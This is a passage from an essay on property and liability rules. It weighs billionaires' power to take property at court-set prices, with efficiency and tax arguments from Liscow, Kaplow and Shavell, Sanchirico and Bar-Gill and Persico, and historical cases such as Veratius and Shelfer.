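Defenders of liability rules can answer that requiring consent is unfair in a different way. A liability rule gives the taker the whole surplus, but a veto lets the owner try to capture it. An owner who guesses how rich the buyer is might ask for $9 million, although she did nothing to create his fortune or his desire for her house. If she guesses wrong and insists on $12 million, the sale fails and neither gets any of the surplus. When a project needs many parcels, as in Calabresi and Melamed's Guidacres example, a few such demands can stop it.

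According to Fennell, Lee goes further and argues that nobody has a right to a share of the surplus from assembling land for a public project, so an owner who doesn't get a share has lost nothing that was hers. Eminent domain exists to stop owners from using their leverage to demand such a share, so paying them for losing that leverage would be inconsistent.

Requiring the owner's consent doesn't remove the advantages of wealth either. In a footnote, Nozick imagines a rich and malicious enemy who buys all the land around someone's home, so that the victim can't leave without trespassing. Every purchase is voluntary, so Nozick needs a separate limit on transfers to rule out this scheme.

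The holdout argument is much stronger for Guidacres than for the billionaire. Nozick himself would allow some boundary crossings without consent when getting it beforehand is impossible or very expensive. Taking land from 1,000 owners might qualify, but a billionaire who wants one house can make its owner an offer. If they fail to agree, he goes without the house, whereas failed negotiations in Guidacres could leave a town without a park.

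Fennell accepts that fair compensation can leave out part of what owners lose, because owners benefit from public goods and services that the state could not provide if each of them had a veto. One can therefore imagine them agreeing in advance to give up some of their rights when the public needs their land. Fennell notes that this bargain is no longer reciprocal if the state regularly uses eminent domain for powerful private parties against people with less power. A homeowner who gives up her house for a road can drive on that road and on others that people gave up their houses for. If a billionaire takes her house for its view, she may get only the court-set price.

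## Are takings by the rich efficient, and should taxes deal with the unfairness?

Economists can defend a billionaire who takes a house for its view. If he pays for all the harm he causes and still thinks the house worth having, he values it more than the owner does, and she is no worse off by her own valuation. Stopping him would waste the difference between what the house is worth to him and what it is worth to her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Posner claimed more generally that legal rules ought to maximise total willingness to pay.

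In *Is Efficiency Biased?* (2018), Liscow explains the appeal of this standard before criticising it. Nobody can observe how much well-being a house gives someone, but market prices show at least roughly what people will pay. The standard also follows people's own preferences rather than an official's. Some economists also expect that if a government adopts enough efficient policies, most people will lose from some, gain from others and end up ahead. According to Liscow, most scholars in the field treat well-being as the real goal and efficiency as a practical way of reaching it. Their defence of the billionaire therefore depends on how closely willingness to pay tracks well-being.

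### The poor man's book

Dworkin (1980), in *Is Wealth a Value?*, attacked that connection with an example that Liscow retells. Derek is poor and loves a book he owns, but he needs money so badly that he would sell it for $2. Amartya is rich and only mildly interested in the book, but would pay $3. A government that wanted to maximise willingness to pay would take the book from Derek and give it to Amartya, even if Derek got nothing. Total willingness to pay would rise by a dollar, but well-being would probably fall. Liscow also cites C. Edwin Baker's *The Ideology of the Economic Analysis of Law* (1975), an earlier attack on measuring value by what people can pay.

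Under a liability rule, Amartya would have to pay for the book. If he pays $2, Derek is no worse off by his own valuation, and Dworkin's example is much less persuasive. But Derek's price is low only because he is poor, so poor people's property is cheap to take even with full compensation. Liscow adds that in many markets Derek and Amartya would already have made a deal. A liability rule matters most when the owner has refused to sell or nobody has asked her, and in those cases a court has little evidence of what she would accept.

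If the court sets the price too low, a taking can be efficient and still do far more harm than good. Suppose an owner has $200,000 in savings besides her house and would not sell the house for less than $600,000. A billionaire would pay up to $1 million for it, and the court sets the price at $400,000. She loses the equivalent of $200,000, as much as she has in savings. He gains the equivalent of $600,000, so the taking is efficient, with a net gain of $400,000.

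The result is very different if well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, as in the earlier calculation. The owner would need $800,000 in total to be as well off as before, but she has only $600,000. Her loss is ln(800,000) − ln(600,000), or about 0.288. The billionaire gains 0.001 from the house and loses 0.0004 by paying for it, for a net gain of 0.0006. Her loss is nearly 500 times his net gain.

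An economist may refuse to compare two people's well-being, and one attraction of the Kaldor-Hicks criterion is that it avoids such comparisons. But without some comparison, nobody can say that the billionaire's taking did more good than harm either. They can say only that he could have paid her the missing $200,000 and still been better off.

### Parks, laundromats and homes

Dworkin's book is a single example, and Liscow asks how general the problem is. He imagines a city that can build neighbourhood parks for $1 million each. Residents of a rich neighbourhood would pay $2 million for one, and residents of a poor neighbourhood would pay $500,000, even though a park would improve life equally in both. An efficient city builds only the rich neighbourhood's park.

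Liscow classifies efficient policies by how a person's entitlements change as that person gets richer. He calls a policy rich-biased if the person gets more, poor-biased if the person gets less, and neutral if income makes no difference. These labels describe only who gets the goods, so a neutral policy can still add more to one person's well-being than to another's.

He illustrates the difference with a factory that could stop its smoke by installing $5,000 scrubbers. A court holds the factory liable only if the smoke does more than $5,000 of harm, measured by what the victim would pay to avoid it.

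| Who suffers the smoke | Harm if the victim is rich | Harm if the victim is poor | Who gets clean air |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laundromat that would need a $10,000 air purifier | $10,000 | $10,000 | Both |
| A homeowner whom the smoke makes ill | $10,000 | $2,500 | Only the rich homeowner |

The laundromat's owner loses $10,000 of profit whether she is rich or poor, and a dollar of profit is worth a dollar to anyone. Liscow therefore expects efficient rules for disputes between businesses to be neutral between rich and poor. Such rules still favour one side in each case, but the gains to each group could plausibly balance across many cases. But the rich will usually pay more than the poor for health, quiet, safety and most other things people want for themselves. Liscow cites an analysis for the US Environmental Protection Agency suggesting that willingness to pay to avoid death roughly doubles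 when income doubles. On that estimate, it would be efficient to spend about twice as much to save someone earning $120,000 as someone earning $60,000, though he notes that the agency did not use different figures for different incomes.

Poor-biased policies are rare. Liscow suggests that spending on buses might be one, because people with cars may not want them, but the rich would still pay more for transport as a whole.

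Among takers, a developer who wants a site only for profit resembles the laundromat, and a billionaire who wants a view resembles the homeowner. But the developer's choice of site may depend on the owners' wealth. Suppose two families are equally attached to identical houses, but the rich family would not sell for less than $800,000 and the poor family would accept $400,000. If each site is worth $600,000 to a developer who must pay the owner's minimum, he will take only the poor family's house. That family is fully compensated by its own reckoning, but if developers across a city chose sites this way, they would displace poor people rather than rich ones.

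### Does it matter who pays?

Jonathan Choi, a law professor, argues in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias* (2023) that Liscow considers who benefits from a policy but not who pays for it. Choi sees little sense in calling a policy biased for serving the rich if the rich also pay for it. High earners in the United States pay, on average, more than a hundred times as much federal income tax as people in the bottom half. A new national park might be worth more to the rich, but unless it is worth more than a hundred times as much to them, the poor could still be getting the better deal. A poor taxpayer who contributes almost nothing to the park would probably rather have it than not.

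Choi also finds Liscow's definition of bias too broad. A rule that makes arsonists pay for what they burn would count as rich-biased, because rich people own more property, yet most people would call it even-handed. And if the aim is to reduce inequality, Choi sees no reason to stop at neutral policies when poor-biased ones would do more.

His point about funding applies when the taker pays full compensation. If the owner would accept no less than $600,000 and the billionaire pays her $600,000, he covers the full cost of the house, so she does not subsidize his view. She may still object that she got no share of the surplus and had no chance to refuse.

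If he pays only a court-set price of $400,000, she bears a third of the cost. The billionaire may also pay a lot of income tax, but that money goes into the public budget, and the government owes her nothing for the shortfall. Choi himself says that the question of who funds a policy does not arise for legal rules as it does for public spending. His defence of the park depends on thousands of taxpayers contributing roughly in line with their incomes, but a taking can put a large part of the cost on one person, however poor she is.

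### The argument for using taxes

An economist who accepts all this might still want courts to ignore it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, argue that a government that wants to help the poor should do so through income tax, which they define to include payments to people with low incomes. Until then, many scholars thought the choice between taxes and legal rules was open, because taxes discourage work, legal rules that favour the poor distort other behaviour, and nobody could say in general which did more damage. Calabresi wrote in 1991 that it was "far from obvious" that taxes and welfare were more efficient than a mixture of methods.

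Kaplow and Shavell reply that legal rules of this kind discourage work too. Suppose high earners pay income tax at 30 per cent, and a legal rule takes another 1 per cent of their income for the poor. They lose 31 cents of each extra dollar, so they have the same reason to work less as they would under a 31 per cent tax. But the legal rule also distorts the conduct it governs. Lawyers call this the double-distortion argument.

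Their longer example concerns accidents. Incomes are spread evenly between zero and $100,000. Under the efficient rule, people who cause accidents pay for exactly the harm they do, and each person can expect accidents to cost them $1,000, counting precautions, injuries and damages paid, less any damages received. Under a redistributive rule, courts charge rich defendants more and poor ones less. Compared with the efficient rule, this leaves the poorest people $500 better off and the richest $1,000 worse off, with the effect changing steadily in between. People also pay 20 per cent tax on income above $10,000, while those who earn less than that receive 20 per cent of the shortfall.

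Now suppose the government brings back the efficient rule and makes the income tax steeper.

| Income | Redistributive rule: accident costs plus tax | Efficient rule: accident costs plus steeper tax |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $500 − $2,000 = −$1,500 | $1,000 − $2,500 = −$1,500 |
| $50,000 | $1,250 + $8,000 = $9,250 | $1,000 + $8,250 = $9,250 |
| $100,000 | $2,000 + $18,000 = $20,000 | $1,000 + $19,000 = $20,000 |

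Everyone's total cost stays the same, and so does their incentive to work, because an extra dollar of income costs its earner 21.5 cents under either system. That is 20 cents in tax and 1.5 cents in higher accident costs under the redistributive rule, and 21.5 cents in tax under the efficient rule.

But the steeper tax raises an average of $8,250 per person, compared with $8,000 before. The redistributive rule had been wasting $250 per person because it led rich people to spend too much on avoiding accidents and poor people too little. The government can now give everyone $250, which leaves both rich and poor better off than they were under the redistributive rule.

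The same reasoning applies to a court-set price that rises with the taker's wealth. Suppose the owner of a house would sell for no less than $400,000, the court would normally charge that amount, and a rich taker would pay up to $700,000. If the court charges him $800,000 because he is rich, he won't take the house, and the $300,000 surplus is lost. He also has slightly less reason to become richer. If the court charges the normal price and the government taxes him more heavily, he takes the house and other people can share in the gain.

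Kaplow and Shavell add practical objections. Legal rules move money only between the few people who end up in disputes, while taxes reach everyone. A rule that favours all plaintiffs also helps rich plaintiffs who sue poor defendants. When the parties have a contract, the price usually adjusts to cancel whatever the law gives one side.

### A small premium for every owner

Chris Sanchirico, a lawyer and economist, thinks this argument supports a narrower conclusion than Kaplow and Shavell draw. In *Taxes Versus Legal Rules as Instruments for Equity* (1997), he accepted that courts should not tie damages to income, but denied that they should therefore care only about efficiency.

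Sanchirico (2001), in *Deconstructing the New Efficiency Rationale*, illustrates the gap. Suppose courts make defendants pay a tenth of the difference between their own income and the plaintiff's, on top of the usual damages. A defendant who earns $100,000 then pays an extra $8,000 to a plaintiff who earns $20,000. This discourages work, because people who earn more pay more as defendants and receive less as plaintiffs. But if courts instead add $1,000 to every award, nobody's payment depends on what they earn. The extra $1,000 still affects how careful people are, but it does not also distort how much they work.

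His other main argument is that small departures from an efficient rule barely reduce total surplus. An efficient rule maximizes surplus, and, as he writes in the earlier paper, "mountains are flat at the top". A small departure can still move money to people who need it more.

Suppose 100 homeowners would each accept $400,000 for their house. Each house has one potential taker, and the most these takers would pay is spread evenly between $400,000 and $800,000. If the court sets the price at $400,000, every taking is efficient and the takers keep the whole surplus. Now suppose the court adds the same premium to every price, whoever the taker is.

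| Premium per house | Takings prevented | Surplus lost | Extra money for owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | About 1 | $2,000 | $396,000 |
| $40,000 | About 10 | $200,000 | $3.6 million |
| $200,000 | About 50 | $5 million | $10 million |

The smallest premium stops only takers who would barely have gained, so it wastes about half a cent for each dollar it gives the owners. A premium ten times larger stops ten times as many takings, and each would on average have produced ten times as much surplus, so the waste is a hundred times greater, while the owners receive only about nine times as much.

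In his 2014 article, Liscow suggests judging this kind of waste against estimates that roughly a third of each additional tax dollar is lost, mainly because taxes discourage work and investment. In the example above, each extra dollar that a higher premium gives the owners wastes less than a third of a dollar of surplus until the premium reaches about $80,000, and more than that afterward. Liscow calls the one-third figure a rule of thumb, and it is relevant here only if the government would otherwise help the owners through taxes.

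He also argues that some legal changes can redistribute money without distortion. He again uses the example of a factory owned by rich people with poor neighbours. Under a negligence rule, the factory pays only if it fails to take precautions worth their cost, so it takes those precautions and the residents bear the remaining harm. Under strict liability, the factory pays for all the harm. It still takes the same precautions, since any others would cost more than they saved in damages, but the residents now receive compensation for the remaining smoke. Because no payment depends on income, the change gives nobody a reason to work less. The result assumes that the factory stays open and that people don't move to the neighbourhood to collect damages.

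Requiring a billionaire to get an owner's consent can have a similar effect. If they can agree on a price, he gets the house either way, but in the earlier example she might receive about $5.2 million instead of $400,000. Liscow lists easy bargaining and a large income gap between the two sides among the conditions that favour redistribution through legal rules. Both conditions could hold when a billionaire wants one house. Bargaining would not be easy for a town that needs 1,000 parcels for a park, as at Guidacres, and a right to refuse could block the whole project.

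### Would fair adjustments help the rich?

Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor?*, concede that their conclusion has exceptions but doubt that these generally help the poor. Sanchirico had assumed that people differ in ways a tax authority can't see, such as how easily they avoid accidents. Kaplow and Shavell give an example in which his reasoning favours rich defendants. Rich people's yachts collide with the boats of poor fishermen, and some of the yacht owners are clumsy, which makes them worse off than other rich people and more likely to owe damages. Since the government can't identify clumsy people and cut their taxes, it could help them by lowering damages for everyone. The fishermen would then receive less, but a more redistributive income tax could make up their loss.

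If the fishermen were the clumsy ones, the adjustment would go the other way. Kaplow and Shavell say that nobody has the evidence to tell which case is more common, and that a small adjustment might not be worth the effort of working it out. They make a similar point about leisure. Higher damages for yacht accidents could make yachting less attractive and so encourage rich people to work more, which would partly offset the effect of income tax on work. But by the same logic, damages for private jet accidents might need to be lower, because jets save rich people time.

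Sanchirico answers that courts should favour whoever is worse off overall, not whoever is worse off in one activity. He also points out that governments design taxes without knowing exactly whom they will help or how people will respond. By 2001 he had gone further than in his first paper, arguing that courts could improve well-being by considering the parties' incomes, since one distortion may offset another. Kaplow and Shavell agree that counting distortions proves nothing, but maintain that in their model the additional distortion does not offset any other.

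The yacht example is a poor guide to takings by the very rich. A trillionaire is obviously better off than the owner of an ordinary house, so a premium or a right to refuse would clearly favour the poorer side. Kaplow and Shavell could accept this and still say that income tax is the right way to deal with the gap between rich and poor, but that answer depends on whether taxes can do so.

### Can taxes deal with a trillionaire?

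The people in Kaplow and Shavell's model earn their incomes by working. A trillionaire's fortune may grow mainly because his shares rise in value, and he may have little taxable income until he sells them. Sanchirico mentions people with low incomes and low tax bills who live on large inheritances. Kaplow and Shavell note that one could consider taxes on wealth or consumption in addition to an income tax, which could distort saving as well as work. To deal with income tax evasion, they suggest stricter enforcement or luxury taxes. They doubt that a court hearing an accident case could determine someone's true income better than the tax authorities can.

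This is a good objection to a court-set price that depends on the taker's wealth, because a taker who can hide money from a tax authority can probably hide it from a court. It doesn't apply to a right to refuse, because an owner can say no without knowing how rich the taker is, where he keeps his money or which country taxes him.

The tax answer also assumes that governments make the transfers. Liscow notes in his 2018 article that the standard texts mostly claim that governments *should* redistribute through taxes, not that they do. He works out what follows if a policy's effects are "sticky", meaning that no later tax or payment reverses them, but takes no position on how often this happens. He reports that when state courts ordered more school funding, which mostly benefited poor people, legislatures had not offset the gains even decades later. When courts ordered more spending on prisons,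 however, states seem to have cut programmes for people on low incomes. Delay also reduces the value of a transfer. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, a dollar received in ten years is worth 46 cents today.

Liscow also cites contested evidence that American policy follows the preferences of high-income groups much more than those of everyone else. If so, the richest takers would be the hardest to tax. Kaplow and Shavell doubt that courts could avoid this political obstacle, since legislators would notice any large redistribution through legal rules. Choi favours higher taxes on the rich and thinks their absence may be a failure of politics, not a flaw in the idea of efficiency. He may be right about the cause, but a legislature or court choosing a rule for takings still has to consider which transfers are likely to happen.

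Even a very heavy tax would do little to make a court-set price deter the very rich. A trillionaire needs a benefit of 0.0000004 to make taking a $400,000 house seem worthwhile, and a tax that took half his wealth would only double that to 0.0000008. If the tax took 99 per cent, he would still have $10 billion and would need a benefit of only 0.00004, while someone with $2 million would need 0.223.

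The money also might not reach the owner. Suppose the government taxed away the billionaire's entire $9.55 million surplus from the earlier example and divided it equally among the 100,000 people in the owner's town. Each would get $95.50. If the court had underpaid the owner by $200,000, she would have lost her house and still be almost $200,000 short. Kaplow and Shavell say that their argument concerns the overall distribution of income or wealth, not what any particular person deserves to be paid. They also admit that in practice a few people might lose from a change to efficient rules and steeper taxes.

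A government could pay the missing $200,000 specifically to people whose property someone had taken. That would be extra compensation for the taking, paid by taxpayers instead of the taker. If the government charged the taker, it would be raising the court-set price, and the owner would still have no right to refuse.

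## Can owners pay takers to stay away, or take their property back?

An owner who has no right to refuse may still be able to keep her property by paying the taker to leave it alone. In the earlier example, Jack gains $2,000 by taking Jill's car at the court-set price, and Jill loses $5,000. Any payment between those two sums leaves both of them better off than the taking would, and the car stays with the person who values it more. According to Hylton, *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules* (Kaplow and Shavell 1996) showed that when bargaining always succeeds, property ends up with the same people under a property rule as under a liability rule. Under the liability rule, though, Jill has to pay to keep her car.

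### One taker after another

Kaplow and Shavell ask why the law often uses liability rules for pollution and car accidents but generally uses property rules for possessions. Part of their answer is that Jack may not be the only person who wants Jill's car. If Jill pays him $3,000 to go away, someone else can turn up the next day with the same right to take it. Two payments like that would cost her more than the $5,000 she would lose by giving up the car. Kaplow and Shavell say it would be irrational to pay one taker "and then another and another" (quoted in Bar-Gill and Persico, *Exchange Efficiency with Weak Ownership Rights*, 2016). So Jill pays nobody, and Jack takes the car even though she values it more. This happens only because the court has set the damages too low. If Jack had to pay Jill's minimum selling price, he would leave the car alone.

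Kaplow and Shavell think that letting Jill take the car back from Jack would make matters worse. Suppose an object is worth at least $100 to each of two people and the court-set price is $75. Whoever has just lost it gains at least $25 by taking it back, so the takings could go on forever. Ayres reports in *Legal entitlements as auctions* that they expect "destructive contests" that end in force. The only remedy they see is to apply a liability rule to the first taking and a property rule afterwards. Jack could then take the car without Jill's consent, but she would need his consent to get it back.

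### Why the next taker matters

Bar-Gill and Persico reply that if Jack takes the car, he may lose it to the next taker or have to pay that person to leave it alone, so taking it is worth less to him than it first appears. They built a model around this point, which Kaplow and Shavell had acknowledged in a footnote.

Their example has one asset and two periods. Using the asset for one period is worth 10 to its owner, 8 to a taker who appears at the start of the first period, and 7 to another who appears at the start of the second. Anyone who takes it must pay 3 in damages. The takers have all the bargaining power, so each can demand the most that the asset's holder would pay.

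In the second period, if the owner still has the asset, she can use it and get 10, or lose it and get 3, so she would pay up to 7 to keep it. If the first taker has it, he would pay up to 5. The second taker would gain only 4 by taking it, since he would pay 3 for something worth 7 to him. He therefore prefers to be paid to stay away, whoever has the asset. The holder is left with 3 after paying him.

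If the owner keeps the asset in the first period, she gets 10 from using it and 3 from the second period, for a total of 13 before paying the first taker. If she loses it, she gets 3 in damages, so she would pay him up to 10 to stay away. If he took the asset, he would get 8 from using it and 3 from the second period but pay 3 in damages, for a gain of 8. He therefore accepts the 10 instead. If he could have kept the asset for both periods without paying anyone else, taking it would have earned him 13.

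The owner keeps the asset throughout, which is efficient because she values it most. But she pays 10 and then 7 for use worth 20 to her, which leaves her with 3, the same as if she had let the first taker have it. Even with all the bargaining power, she would have to pay each taker as much as they could gain by taking, 9 and then 4, which would leave her with 7.

### Who must have the better protection

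Bar-Gill and Persico prove that an efficient outcome is possible with any number of successive takers, even when damages are very low. Their main condition is that people who value the asset more must not receive much lower damages for losing it than people who value it less. Specifically, the value of one period's use plus the damages for losing the asset must not be lower for someone who values the asset more.

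In their example, an owner values the use of an asset at 10 in each of two periods, and two potential takers value it at 9 and 5. The second taker would owe nothing in court for taking the asset from the owner, but would owe 7 for taking it from the first taker. The owner would have to pay the second taker at least 5 to keep the asset, so it is worth at most 15 to her over the two periods. It is worth 18 to the first taker, because the second taker would not pay 7 for something he values at 5. The first taker therefore ends up with the asset, although he values its use less than the owner does.

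A court that charges everyone the same market price meets this condition. But the outcome can also be inefficient if people who value an asset more are weaker bargainers or are easier to take from. In another of Bar-Gill and Persico's examples, the second taker can dictate terms to the original owner but not to the first taker. The first taker then gains 11 by taking the asset, while the owner would pay only 8 to stop him. Such unequal bargaining power can cause inefficiency under a property rule too. Wealth could create the same imbalance, since a rich person can hire better negotiators and guards.

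### When the owner cannot raise the money

Bar-Gill and Persico put no limit on how much an owner can pay in advance. Adding a limit to their first example changes the result. The first taker would like 10 to stay away, but he gains 8 by taking the asset, so he will accept any offer above 8. If the owner can raise only 6, the first taker takes the asset, uses it for the first period, pays the second taker 5, and uses it again.

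The table compares this with the original result and with a third case, in which the owner has enough money but nobody can take the asset from the first taker.

| Situation | Owner gets | First taker gets | Second taker gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner pays both takers | 3 | 10 | 7 | 20 |
| Owner cannot raise 8 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 16 |
| Nobody can take from the first taker | 3 | 13 | 0 | 16 |

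In the second and third cases, the asset goes to someone who values it less, and 4 units of value disappear. The owner gets 3 in every case. The two takers end up with less money because she is poor, but she is no worse off, since they would have taken everything above 3 anyway.

A loan might solve the problem if the asset earns money. The owner of a delivery van could borrow 8, pay the taker and repay the loan out of the 10 that the van brings in. An owner who values the comfort of living in her own home at 10 gets no cash from it to repay a lender. The home would also be poor security, because if anyone could take it for 3, the lender could count on recovering only 3.

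Even an owner who has enough money to pay a taker to stay away may not do so, because the payment could use up most of her savings. The owner in the earlier example has $200,000 in savings and would not sell her house for less than $600,000, while the billionaire would pay about $500,000 for it. If he takes it at a court-set price of $400,000, he gains about $100,000 and she loses $200,000. Paying him $150,000 to stay away therefore seems to suit both, but it would leave her with only $50,000 in savings.

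If her well-being rises with the logarithm of her money, as in the earlier calculations, she will not agree. Her minimum price of $600,000 implies that living in the house with $200,000 is as good for her as having $800,000 and no house. Any sum with the house is then as good for her as four times that sum without it. After the taking she would have $600,000 and no house, so she would need at least $150,000 left over to be as well off in the house. She has $200,000 now, so she would pay at most $50,000 to keep it, and the billionaire would refuse. Her minimum price is much higher than her offer because an extra dollar would matter less to her with the $800,000 she would have after selling than with the $150,000 she would have after paying him.

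### Getting paid for not taking

Bar-Gill and Persico say their model in effect gives the owner a right to keep the asset and the taker a right to take it. Each right has a price, and neither person has to give theirs up without agreeing. The taker therefore has something to sell, even if he never uses the asset. In the original example, the two takers collect 17 of the 20 without taking anything. Hylton describes an alternative in which a court sets the price for buying off the taker. In his example, a cyclist could pay $75 to end someone else's right to take the bicycle. The taker could not demand more, but the cyclist would still be paying to keep a bicycle they already owned.

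Drug companies have made payments of this kind. If a patent is weak, a generic drug maker can threaten to enter the market, and the patent holder may pay it to wait. Bar-Gill and Persico list a 2008 deal over AstraZeneca's Nexium, a drug with annual sales of $5.6 billion, that delayed generic competition by 6.1 years. The owner in that case was a very large company, so a right to take can be valuable even against a rich owner.

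In the model, a taker gets paid only if his threat to take the asset is credible, meaning that he would not lose by carrying it out. Suppose there is a single period, the owner values the asset at 10 and the taker values it at 7. If damages are 7.5, he would lose by taking it, so the owner can ignore him. If damages are 6.5, he would gain only 0.5 by taking it, but he can demand up to 3.5 to stay away because that is what the owner would lose.

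This helps very rich people because they find more property worth taking at a given price. The billionaire, who only slightly wants the house, can credibly threaten to take it for $400,000. The owner could safely ignore the same threat from someone with $2 million who wanted the house just as little.

A rich taker could profit from taking a house he doesn't want. Suppose the law followed Kaplow and Shavell's remedy and gave him full protection after the first taking. He could take the house, pay the owner $400,000, and offer to sell it back. On the assumptions above, she would pay up to $450,000. If she refused, he could sell to someone else at about the market price and lose little more than the selling costs. He could earn up to $50 million by doing this to 1,000 similar owners, many of whom might pay in advance to avoid the upheaval. He would need up to $400 million available in case they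 all refused, and he would have to avoid selling so many houses at once that prices fell.

Payments like these can also discourage people from improving what they own or finding new uses for it. Smith (2004), in *Property and Property Rules*, imagines someone who buys land because she thinks a rock formation on it will attract tourists in 20 years. If another person takes the land and pays damages, the buyer must either persuade a court that her prediction is right or pay the taker to go away. The more of her gain she expects to share, the less reason she has to look for such opportunities. Bar-Gill and Persico answer that takers may have good ideas for an asset too, and that a liability rule can encourage them to invest in those ideas. Markovits and Schwartz, in *Who Owns What?*, conclude that weak property rights are often better for moving assets to the people who value them most, while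 strong rights are often better for investment.

### Could others take from a rich taker?

If everyone had a right to take, a billionaire's property would also be at risk. In the original example, this risk reduces the first taker's gain from 13 to 8. But the right is useful only to someone who can pay the court-set price, so most of the danger to the billionaire would come from other rich people. An owner with $200,000 cannot credibly threaten to take his $30 million estate unless someone lends her the rest, while he can threaten to take her house without borrowing.

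The owner could also make his property harder to take. Bar-Gill and Persico mention secure locations and security systems among the reasons some people may be less vulnerable than others. The third row of the table shows how this difference can lead to an inefficient taking. The first taker gains 13 because nobody can take from him, while the owner would pay only 10 to stop him. Smith expects both sides to waste money, owners on fences and alarms and takers on finding ways around them.

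Taking the property back looks easier, because the owner has just received the court-set price. If that price is still $400,000, she could use the money to take back her house. But if she had to repay a $300,000 mortgage out of the compensation, she would have $100,000 left, plus her $200,000 in savings, and would need to borrow another $100,000. If the billionaire could then take the house again, she might have to repeat the process many times. At $20,000 a round for lawyers and moving, ten rounds would cost her the equivalent of all her savings and him 0.02 per cent of his fortune.

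Ayres suggests stopping the cycle by raising the price each time. The process would then be a kind of auction, except that the loser would receive the last price paid. Ayres argues that when people do not know each other's valuations and cannot bargain, extra rounds can help get property to whoever values it most.

A rising price could also let the owner benefit from the billionaire's wealth. Suppose she has no mortgage, he takes the house for $400,000, and each later taking costs $50,000 more than the one before. She takes it back for $450,000, he pays $500,000, and so on. With $200,000 in savings, she can take it back four times. If he retakes it each time, his last payment is $800,000 and she nets $600,000 for the house, which is her minimum. An owner with no savings could not afford even the first retaking and would get $400,000. The owner with savings also takes a serious risk, because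 if the billionaire stops after her fourth retaking, she has the house but no money.

In *A Critique of 'Tangibility' as the Basis for Property Rules*, Ayres and Goldbart argue that courts can adjust damages to encourage only efficient takings, even when there are many takers or when owners can take their property back. Smith doubts that courts would have the information to do this well, since a court may be no better than a buyer at judging an owner's claims.

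### What has to go right

Bar-Gill and Persico's model assumes that everyone knows what the asset is worth to everyone else. In reality, a taker might demand 10 from an owner who has only 9. If he does not believe her when she says so, he will take the asset and gain 8, although both would have preferred a payment of 9. Not knowing each other's valuations can also prevent mutually beneficial sales under a property rule, and Kaplow and Shavell concluded that either rule might work better. But they thought property rules would be better if current owners usually valued their things more than takers did. When negotiations fail, a property rule then leaves things with the people who value them more, whereas a liability rule lets takers get them. Most homeowners probably do value their homes more than takers would, since owners who value a house at less than its market price have a reason to sell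 it.

The takers in the model also arrive one at a time. Bar-Gill and Persico observe that if several arrived together, each might try to be the last to accept payment, to demand more. This is the Guidacres problem in reverse, with takers holding out against a single owner.

In the model, a taker who accepts payment to stay away never returns, because courts enforce his promise. Bar-Gill and Persico acknowledge that some contracts might soon stop being enforceable, so the taker could come back, but they argue that this need not lead to inefficiency. If the owner can also retake the asset, the taker has less to gain from taking it and will accept a smaller payment. That argument works only if the owner can afford to retake it. A rich taker who controls many companies might also send a different one to take the asset each time, unless the contract covered them all. In a footnote, Bar-Gill and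 Persico concede that their analysis would not apply if an owner had to bargain so constantly that she could not enjoy the asset.

Finally, everyone has to think ahead. Bar-Gill and Persico (2019) argue in *Bounded Rationality and the Theory of Property* that liability rules are not reliably efficient because real people struggle to look more than a few steps ahead. In their original example, a first taker who forgot about the second would expect to gain 13 by taking the asset, so he would turn down the owner's offer of 10 to stay away. After taking the asset, he would discover that he had to pay the second taker 5 to keep it. Under a property rule, he would not have to predict what later takers would do, because none of them could take the asset without his consent.

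## When have courts and legislatures let rich actors take and pay?

Outside these models, nobody has a general right to take whatever they can pay for. But courts and legislatures have let some people, including rich ones, take specific things, from someone's quiet evening to a whole neighbourhood. A judge, jury or statute usually set the price, but the outcome often depended on something else, such as a promise of jobs or a vague contract clause.

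### The slave with the purse

The Twelve Tables, Rome's law code of around 450 BC, set a payment of 25 asses (bronze coins) for a minor assault. In *Noctes Atticae* (1927 translation), a Roman miscellany of the second century AD, Gellius tells of Lucius Veratius, who amused himself by slapping free men in the face. A slave followed him with a purse full of asses and counted out 25 to each victim. The praetors, the magistrates who ran the courts, afterwards declared the provision obsolete and announced that they would appoint arbiters to assess damages.

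Veratius could do this partly because the fine of 25 asses had become trivial for everyone. In Gellius's book, the philosopher Favorinus tells the story and asks who would be so poor that 25 asses would keep him from hitting someone. A jurist, Sextus Caecilius, replies that an as weighed a pound when the lawmakers chose the figure, so 25 of them were a heavy weight of copper. *Aulus Gellius Noctes Atticae 20.1.12-13* (Walker 2006) traces the coin's decline from the original pound of 336 grams to 168 grams by 217 BC, when Rome was at war with Carthage, and 56 grams by 211 BC. Walker thinks the slaps happened after that, partly because 25 of the original asses would have weighed 8.4 kilograms, too much for a small purse. She attributes the weakness of the fine to inflation, though prices need not have risen sixfold, since the coin had become a token worth more than its metal.

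The other cause was Veratius's wealth. Inflation lowered the real price of a slap for every Roman, but he is the only one in the story who slapped people for sport. In the earlier calculation, a price deters someone according to the share of their wealth it takes, so cutting the price to a sixth has the same effect on a person as making him six times richer.

The two causes need different remedies. Multiplying the fine by six would have restored its effect on ordinary Romans, but a man a thousand times richer would still hardly have noticed it. Arbiters could raise awards as prices rose and award more for worse insults. To stop Veratius, though, they would have had to charge him well above the harm he did, and Gellius doesn't report whether they could.

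The story may also have been embellished over time. Walker found no other mention of Veratius in any known text. She dates the event to about two centuries before Labeo, the jurist Gellius cites for the story, wrote about it.

### Engines beside a pub

In the 1890s an electricity company installed large engines next to a London public house. *Shelfer v City of London Electric Lighting Co* (Case Judgments) describes how the vibration, noise and digging damaged the building and disturbed its occupier, Shelfer, and his family. Shelfer sued for nuisance, which is interference with someone's use of their land. Since 1858 Parliament had allowed judges to award damages instead of an injunction, a court order to stop. The trial judge awarded damages, which would have let the company carry on at a price he set.

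In 1895 the Court of Appeal reversed him and granted the injunction. E-Law Resources' *Shelfer v City of London Electric Lighting Co* quotes Lord Justice Lindley, who said the courts had never let a wrong continue "simply because the wrongdoer is able and willing to pay". He added that it made no difference if the wrongdoer was in some sense a public benefactor, such as a gas or water company. He thought Parliament, unlike judges, could weigh a project's value to the public and override people's rights by statute. The company's money therefore gave it no advantage in court, though it could still offer Shelfer as much as it liked for his consent.

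The court allowed exceptions. According to Estates Gazette, a judge could award damages instead of an injunction if the injury was small, it could be measured in money, a small payment would be adequate compensation, and an injunction would be oppressive. A rich company couldn't meet the first and third conditions by offering a large sum, because they required the injury and the adequate payment to be small.

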